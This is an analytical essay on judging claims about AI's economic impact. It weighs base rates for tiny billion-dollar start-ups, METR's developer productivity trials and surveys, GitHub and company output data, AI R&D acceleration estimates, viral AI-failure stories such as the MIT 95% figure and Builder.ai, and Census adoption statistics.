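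Small teams built very valuable companies before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had 55 when Facebook agreed to pay about $19 billion in 2014. Both depended on cheap rented servers and phone makers' app stores, much as Medvi depends on OpenLoop.

### How many would exist without AI?

A few tiny companies would have become very valuable without AI, so one example does not show that AI has changed anything. A forecaster needs to know how many to expect without it. Apart from Lee's rate of one in 1,500, the numbers in this example are invented. If investors back 15,000 ambitious start-ups a year, Lee's rate implies that about ten of them will eventually reach a billion dollars. If one in 50 of those gets there with fewer than 20 employees, that makes 0.2 such companies a year, or 0.6 over the three years from 2024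 to 2026.

If such companies appear independently and at a steady rate, the number in a period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With an expected number m, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = m^k × e^(-m) / k!

At m = 0.6, the chance of at least one headline about a tiny billion-dollar company is 45% even if AI had no effect. If AI had raised the rate tenfold, the chance would be 99.8%. The likelihood ratio for hearing of at least one is therefore only 2.2 to 1.

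A count is much more informative. The table shows how likely each result would be at the old rate and how strongly an exact count would favour a higher rate. A ratio below 1 favours the old rate.

| Companies found in three years | Chance of at least this many at the old rate | Ratio for a threefold rise | Ratio for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.9 to 1 | 0.05 to 1 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.45 to 1 |
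| 3 | 2.3% | 8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 24 to 1 | 45 to 1 |

If a thorough search found only one such company, that would be strong evidence against a tenfold rise, under which we would expect about six. Finding three would be reasonable evidence that the rate had gone up, and finding four would be strong evidence.

The old rate is a guess, though, and the conclusion depends on it. If the true expected number was 1.8 over three years, three or more companies would turn up by chance 27% of the time, and a forecaster should wait for at least five. The calculation also assumes that the companies are independent. If four sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs had reached a billion dollars in sales at once, the drug shortage would explain most of their success, and they should count as closer to one company than four.

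Altman's original prediction was much stricter, which makes it a better test. Suppose that without AI, only one billion-dollar company in 1,000 would have had a single person in it. The expected number over three years would be 0.03, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 3%. If AI raised that rate a hundredfold, the chance would be 95%. One confirmed case would therefore be about 32 times as likely with the rise as without it, which is enough to change most people's minds.

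Medvi does not meet that definition. It has two employees, but it also relies on contractors and many people at other firms, and the billion dollars refers to sales it had not yet made. Overlooking any of these differences means counting more companies that could have existed without AI. A test of the prediction should fix the definition before looking for companies, because choosing it after seeing Medvi makes the prediction almost certain to pass.

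### When old base rates stop applying

A serious objection is that all these rates come from a period when founders needed staff. If AI makes it much cheaper to write software, produce advertising and answer customers, the share of one-person companies that grow large should rise, and a forecaster who relied on the old rate would notice the change too late. Gallagher built Medvi with the tools of 2024, including a chatbot that had to be corrected because it kept giving out lasagne recipes. The agents that rewrote Bun in 11 days were far more capable, so experience with the earlier tools may be a poor guide to what a founder starting now could do.

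Some recent data point the same way. Carta, a company that keeps start-ups' ownership records, found that about 36% of the start-ups formed on its platform in the first half of 2025 had a single founder, up from about 24% in 2019. In June 2025 the website builder Wix bought Base44, a tool that makes apps from users' descriptions, for about $80 million. Maor Shlomo had started it alone about six months earlier, and it had a handful of employees when he sold it. In November 2025 the company behind Cursor reported more than $1 billion in annualised revenue with a team of a little over 300, or around $3 million per person. That is about three times the revenue per person at Hims, though Cursor, like Medvi, pays much of its revenue to suppliers.

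The number of new businesses is a less reliable sign. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications for new businesses in 2019, according to the Census Bureau, and more than 5 million every year from 2021 to 2025. Most of the increase came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Many applications never lead to a working business, and only about a third come from applicants the bureau considers likely to hire anyone.

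More attempts would also produce more successes, even if each founder's odds stayed the same. With 50% more start-ups, the expected number of successes in the worked example would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A forecast of how many tiny billion-dollar companies there will be should include this effect. Each founder's odds could even fall, because cheaper entry attracts people with weaker ideas and gives every founder more competitors. This may already be happening with apps, where more releases do not necessarily bring more downloads.

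Rented cloud servers, which sharply cut the cost of starting an internet company from about 2006, are a useful precedent. Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018) that investors responded by putting small sums into many more start-ups and abandoning more of them. So the old failure rate did stop applying, but cheaper entry brought more abandoned companies as well as new opportunities. A forecast based only on Instagram would have missed the added failures.

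AI also lowers some obstacles to building a company much more than others. Gallagher's tools could produce a website in days, but they could not make customers want the product, keep competitors away or satisfy the FDA. Medvi charged about the same as its rivals, which suggests that its low running costs gave it little advantage on price. The old rates are probably far too pessimistic for a business whose main expense used to be programmers, but they should be closer to right for one that depends on a licence, a scarce product or customers' trust.

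The five-year outcomes that would settle the argument won't be known until late 2027 or 2028 for companies founded in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Until then, forecasters can track how many single-founder companies survive two years, how many earn more than $10 million without hiring, and whether their share of all new companies' revenue is growing. These measures should rise well before many one-person companies reach a billion dollars, because many more companies should reach ten million than a billion. If AI were making companies like Medvi common, there should already have been many smaller successes, in many industries and without a drug shortage to help them.

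## Programmers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up

A reporter could read the financial records of Medvi's sales, but a programmer who says AI made them ten times faster usually has no record of how long the same work would have taken without it. Such a claim is a self-report, meaning a person's or firm's own estimate of what AI did for them.

Jarred Sumner reported that his agents rewrote Bun in 11 days, and he estimated that a small team would have taken a year. That implies a speedup of more than tenfold, but nobody translated the code by hand to test his estimate. One developer told METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that some tasks take two hours with AI and 20 without. An MIT economist quoted in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* had heard that developers "can do in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day".

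All of these people may be sincere, but each claim compares a time that someone experienced with a time that someone imagined.

### A trial that measured both times

Between February and June 2025, METR compared how much developers thought AI sped them up with how long their work took. It paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

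The slowdown is uncertain because the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero and the trial had only 16 participants, who were working on code they already knew with the tools of early 2025. The evidence that they overestimated AI's benefit is stronger. They would have overestimated it by about 20 percentage points even if AI had made no difference to their speed, and the measured gap was about 40.

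One trial shows that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but it gives little idea of how wrong they usually are. A forecaster therefore can't just subtract 40 points from every programmer's claim. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They completed more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

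| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. When METR published the numbers in early 2026, it warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's effect on these developers, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data.

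Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The developer with the two-hour and 20-hour tasks said they avoided submitting such tasks because METR might have assigned them to the group without AI.

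Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so it saves 22% overall. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

Other, smaller problems skewed the results in different directions. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, work without AI would look faster than it really was. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

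Selection also skewed the data from METR's trial, but in the opposite direction from viral stories. Such stories tend to come from people for whom AI worked unusually well, and the trial had lost many of those people and many of the tasks they would have posted about. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

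It is harder to say how much too low the estimate is. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI cut task time by 6% overall. It cut time by 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted, before the random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains were near the top of the observed range, the saving rose to about 20%.

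TFD's assumptions favour a large gain, but 20% is not an upper limit. Developers withheld tasks because they expected extreme gains on them, so those gains could be larger than any in the sample. However, METR thinks this selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. If AI saved 6% of the time on submitted work and 90% on withheld work, the withheld work would have to make up 52% of a developer's workload, measured by how long it takes without AI, for their overall speed to double. The trial is therefore hard to reconcile with a doubling for its typical participant in late 2025, let alone a tenfold gain. It is easily consistent with a tenfold gain on a few tasks, and it provides no evidence about the developers who refused to join.

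METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign AI use by developer instead of by task. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to join.

### Speed and value

People increasingly refuse to work without AI, so researchers may have to rely more on asking them how much it helps. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

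METR gives an example of how AI can speed up work much more than it raises the work's value. A researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week as usual and the other four using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher is working 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters to the research, AI has barely changed the value of the week's work.

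Someone who spent a third of the week on projects like that website would be working more than ten times as fast, by the same arithmetic. They could honestly post that AI had given them a tenfold gain, even though their employer might notice little difference. A forecaster who reads such a post should find out whether the person would have done the work at all without AI.

The respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The 2025 estimate covers the months in which METR measured a slowdown in a different group of programmers. The two results don't directly contradict each other, but the slowdown is a reason to doubt the size of the reported gains more than their upward trend.

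The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusual experiences or strong views. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff were more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but the staff may instead have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less.

As a rough check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. That suggests they value the tools highly, though METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work.

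AI companies also use surveys like this to judge how close their models are to speeding up AI research. METR found that the surveys behind Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

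### An audit of seven tenfold claims

Seven of the 349 respondents (2%) gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR examined these seven responses in detail, which few people have done with claims of this kind.

Two of the seven had used AI on work with public results, which METR could inspect. METR was confident that both had overstated how much more valuable their work had become. Outsiders could see no enormous increase in value, although some valuable work is never made public. This is the strongest part of the audit because the reviewers could compare each claim with a product.

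Another two described agents doing things that did not match METR's sense of what agents could do. METR was only "somewhat suspicious" of these. This is much weaker evidence, because the reviewers had not seen the work, and in the spring of 2026 a sceptic's idea of agents' abilities might easily have been a few months out of date.

One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work. METR suspected that this person was producing much more, or producing it faster, without making the output ten times as valuable. This case is probably closest to the sincere tenfold claims that programmers share online. Such a claim can be roughly true about quantity and still mislead someone forecasting economic effects.

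The last two had given too little information for METR to judge.

METR upheld none of the five claims it could assess, but five is a small sample. Even if one in five extreme claims were accurate, a sample of five would contain no accurate ones about a third of the time. METR also admits that reviewers' own biases can strongly affect a review like this, and it is the organisation whose staff reported the smallest gains. Forecasters should treat claims of a tenfold gain in value as probably overstated, but should not rule out such gains.

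If those seven people had been the only ones to post their results, readers would have seen seven reports of tenfold gains and nothing from the other 342.

### From more code to more software

Records of what programmers produce avoid the problem of relying on self-reports. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers using data from 2022 to 2026. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied records of when people started using particular AI tools.

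Demirer and colleagues distinguished three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, sync agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside them, and async agents complete tasks on their own. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They did not compare adopters with developers who had yet to adopt the tool, because many of those might have been using some other AI privately.

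The table shows a developer's output after adopting all three generations, as a multiple of what it would have been without them. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
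| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A programmer could truthfully report a gain of 17 times or 1.3 times, depending on what they counted. Excluding async agents, the study found that commits rose by about 140% and releases by 30%, which is still a very large drop. The usual summary slightly exaggerates this drop by giving the rise in commits as 180%, which includes async agents. Eastwood explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect of async agents on releases because these agents cannot release software directly.

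These results compare developers who chose to adopt AI with those who had not, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Developers may pick up a new tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI. Their estimates for autocomplete were also consistent with an earlier field experiment on the same tool.

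Researchers looked for extra software in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, with sharp increases at Apple and Chrome, a milder one at Google and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The data can't show whether this is because the extra apps are poor or because people take time to discover new ones.

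Releases and app ratings are imperfect measures of useful software. One release may contain far more improvements than it used to, and Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly. Their data also exclude most of the software that companies write for their own use, which many programmers work on.

### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the theory of weak links. If a product passes through several stages and a later stage cannot speed up, extra output from earlier stages mostly piles up in front of it. A programmer who produces ten times as much code still needs someone to review it, decide what to release and find users for it.

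Economists describe how well one input can make up for a shortage of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are useless except in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for extra human attention. A simple version of their model, with equal weight on both inputs, is

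Y = [(X^(-3) + H^(-3)) / 2]^(-1/3)

where X is the output that arrives from the previous stage, H is human effort at this stage, Y is what comes out, and all three equal 1 before AI. The exponent follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 - 1) / 0.25 = -3. The equal weights are only an illustration. If H stays at 1 at every stage, the model gives these results.

| Code written | Gain after one human stage | Gain after two human stages |
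|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 21% | 9% |
| 10 times as much | 26% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 10% |

In this model, once AI has doubled the amount of code, further increases add almost nothing to the final output. A forecaster who saw programmers' gains in writing code rise from twofold to tenfold should therefore expect almost no increase in finished software, rather than five times as much.

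Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Sync agents raised releases by a further 20%, and Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help at later stages of development. The gains from AI therefore depend heavily on whether it can take over reviewing, testing and decision-making.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and gave them a year to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

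AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This gave a gain of 1.46 times at the April 2026 level of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. The remaining increase occurred among all developers at once, and some of it may also have come from AI, for instance through better models. He and colleagues therefore put the total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

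The company was also unusually well suited to AI, because it had many new projects and didn't limit what its engineers could spend on the tools. The gain was 44% on code started since 2022 but only 12% on older code, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's 2025 trial, whose participants mostly had long experience with established projects.

Averages hid large differences between people. The heaviest quarter of AI users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, average users 5% to 26% more, and light users no more. Producing more may itself lead people to use AI more, so the threefold figure may overstate AI's effect. An engineer in the top quarter could truthfully post about tripling their output, but the post would give readers a poor idea of the rest of the company.

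He and colleagues checked whether people had met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that they had not. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than the total. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose 1.7 times.

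The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to change later. Review has also thinned elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code in June 2026 than in early 2024. The rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level for AI-assisted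 changes and to 46% for the rest.

A weak link can disappear because AI becomes good enough to do the work or because people stop doing it, and the number of pull requests rises in both cases. A forecaster needs to look at later faults and repair costs to judge whether the gains will last, but He and colleagues could not measure these well.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

For AI forecasters, the most important question about these speedups is whether AI helps the companies that build it improve it faster. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data on its models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

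METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR estimated the pace from what the models could do at different dates, so that part of the estimate does not rely on employees' impressions.

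Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument. Still, the central figures are close to the typical gains that technical workers reported in METR's spring survey, and far below the tenfold claims.

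Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated another METR measure, the time horizon, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

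ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore trust the speed of the trend more than the exact horizon of any one model.

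A model with a two-hour time horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and suit someone with little background, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the extrapolations go beyond what METR measured, these gaps are a better argument against careless extrapolation than against the chart.

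The models were much weaker on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends on choosing good questions, the weak-link theory predicts that poor judgement will limit the gains from faster coding.

METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity as low as 0.25, unless AI already helps with the later stages of research or the well-defined tasks in METR's analysis leave out the work that is still slow. The evidence that might decide between these explanations is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the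 analysis of several bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They knew better than most that programmers overestimate their gains. If METR's central estimate is right, they underestimated the speed-up, though the tenfold claims were still far too high.

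## Viral stories of AI failure

Forecasters can also be too sceptical, because stories of AI failure go viral too, as Klarna's supposed reversal did. A big number that contradicts AI companies' promises spreads as well as a success story, because readers who are tired of those promises like to share it.

A single failure is as weak a guide to the typical success rate as a single success. If 50 companies each tried an AI project with an independent 90% chance of success, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one failed.

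### The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail

In August 2025 a claim spread that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots (small trials) had failed. It came from Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". Between January and June 2025 they had interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

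Their main chart shows what share of organisations reached each stage with two kinds of tool.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated one | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successful implementation | 40% | 5% |

The 95% failure figure includes every organisation that did not succeed with a task-specific AI tool, even the 40% that never looked at one and another 40% that looked but ran no pilot. Only 15% ran a pilot that did not succeed. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was about 75%. For chatbots it was about 20%.

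The confusion came partly from the report itself. Challapally and colleagues wrote in their summary that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were earning millions. Elsewhere they wrote that 5% of custom tools reach production, and that 5% of large companies have built AI into their work at scale. These three claims have different denominators and can't all follow from the same chart.

The samples behind the chart are also small. Challapally and colleagues say sample sizes vary by category. If the percentages came from the 52 organisations they interviewed, about ten had run a pilot of a task-specific tool and about three had succeeded. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%.

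The definition of success in the chart was strict: a tool counted only if users or executives had said it caused a marked and sustained improvement in productivity or profit. According to the appendix, the test was instead use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the team measured returns six months after the pilot. But large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so some projects that were going well would have counted as failures. Challapally and colleagues concede that six months may be too short. They finished in June 2025, so any pilot with a full six-month follow-up had ended by about December 2024, and the result reflects the tools of that year.

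Other findings from the MIT NANDA team suggest more success with AI than the 5% figure does. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, although only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The 5% figure excludes any gains from this unofficial use. The team also reported that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and in-house tools about 33%, both far above 5%. However, nearly the same two numbers appear in a table as shares of all deployments rather than as success rates, and the team admits that it lacked precise data on how many projects companies had started.

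The team blamed the failures on AI tools that do not remember or learn, and named NANDA's own framework among the remedies. This does not make the 95% figure false, but a group promoting a remedy benefits from a high failure rate, much as Klarna benefited from a high estimate of how much work its assistant did.

Another survey from the same summer got a nearly opposite result. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School (2025) questioned about 800 American business leaders between 26 June and 11 July. Three in four reported positive returns on generative AI, according to Wharton's summary. This number is probably too high, because leaders who approved the spending have a reason to think it paid off. The two surveys also used different standards, so a company with a small gain would count as a success for Wharton but a failure for Challapally and colleagues.

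The MIT figure supports the conclusion that, by early 2025, few of the organisations in the sample had a custom AI tool with a large and visible effect on their business. That was a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid change in 2025, but it was weak evidence about how often AI tools work when companies try them.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a start-up backed by Microsoft, sold apps made with the help of an AI called Natasha. When it went bankrupt in 2025, many outlets reported that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

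Gergely Orosz, who had tested Klarna's assistant, repeated the claim in his newsletter. He retracted it a week later, after talking to several former Builder.ai engineers. *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025) describes a real code generator that about 15 engineers had built on top of GPT and Claude. It planned a change, wrote the tests, generated the code and submitted it only if the tests passed. The team ran its own benchmarks on each new model and switched to whichever did best.

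Builder.ai did use human programmers to build apps for customers. Between 500 and 1,000 developers in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere worked for it through outsourcing firms, and Orosz thinks the number 700 probably came from them. The company had not hidden them. Its 2021 marketing had Natasha promise that "my network of geeks" would build the customer's app.

Orosz also explains why the hoax would have made little sense. A customer who waits 10 to 30 minutes for a reply will not believe it comes from a machine. By 2024 a language model could write code faster than a person, so engineers told to imitate an AI quickly would have used a language model.

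Orosz's sources were former employees who feared that the story would damage their careers, so they had a reason to defend the product. But they gave details that others could check, and videos from April 2024 showed the generator at work. The rival account had much weaker support. According to Orosz, the Financial Times traced it to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer shared it with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and publications quoted the LinkedIn post. The interviews do not settle how much of a typical customer's app the AI wrote.

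Builder.ai collapsed after allegations about its accounts. It cut its 2024 revenue estimate from $220 million to about $55 million and its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. Its lenders then seized its remaining cash. A forecaster who believed the viral version would have concluded that AI could not write useful code in 2024, but the evidence was about the company's bookkeeping.

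The claim continued to circulate after it was corrected. OECD's *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, includes an article from 1 September, almost three months after Orosz's correction, whose headline mentions 700 Indian programmers. The accompanying explanation still states that the company "actually used human labor". Anyone who estimates how often AI products are fake by counting incidents in such a database will include this one.

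### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the best regular measure of AI use in American business. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each business is surveyed every 12 weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they had used AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

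The survey's results are harder to compare over time because the question has changed twice. From September 2023, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", which nearly doubled the rate at once. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because of a presidential order on terminology. Willison (2026) quotes the wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The latest also has a longer list of examples, including marketing and coding, which could prompt more businesses to answer yes.

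Official data can also produce misleading stories of failure. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the rate had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison updated the chart a year later and found that, under the broader question, the rate for these businesses had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The dip was real in the data, but a forecaster who extended it would have predicted a decline when adoption in fact rose.

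Businesses' own plans were a better guide to adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about 9% were using it at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the autumn, 24.6% were using it, slightly more than expected. Plans haven't always been this accurate. TechInformed reports that adoption was at first lower than expected and then higher.

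Other surveys give much higher rates. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement to measurement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025, and *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown 2026) explains how their methods differ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) recalculates the Census rate, weighting firms by number of employees. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich 2026) adds data from the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey.

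| What the figure counts | Period | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
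| US firms whose executives report AI use, weighted by employees | Late 2025 | 78% | Brown |
| Managers and staff worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

A writer could accurately quote the bottom row in a story about AI's success or the top row in a story about its failure. None of these rates measures how much work AI does. In the Census data, a company where one person drafts a weekly newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed over its customer service to AI. The person who fills in the form may also not know about colleagues who use AI through their own accounts, which is one possible reason the rate for workers is so much higher than the rate for firms.

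### Effects on jobs and productivity

The newest large study of jobs, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), looks at AI agents. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues could not observe which companies used agents, so they inferred each company's exposure from its share price. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens. They counted tokens as agentic if the model's response ended by calling a software tool. For each listed company, they measured how much its shares tended to rise in weeks when agentic use grew fast, after allowing for movements in the whole market. They then compared this exposure with the company's later job advertisements, using 34.8 million postings from 1,784 listed companies.

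Companies with higher exposure later advertised fewer jobs. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% over nine. Borri and colleagues also compared postings before and after the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. Before the release, exposure had no significant relation to postings. Over the six months after it, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower growth. The decline was in non-senior jobs. The effect on senior jobs was not statistically significant, and advertised wages did not fall.

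This is the best evidence so far that agents are reducing hiring, but it has large gaps. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and a company can be exposed to AI agents without using them, although the more exposed companies did mention AI agents more often in later filings. The companies in the sample account for about 18% of US postings. The study compares companies with one another, so it cannot show the total effect on jobs. Small or new companies may have hired the people whom exposed companies did not. Job postings also don't always lead to hires.

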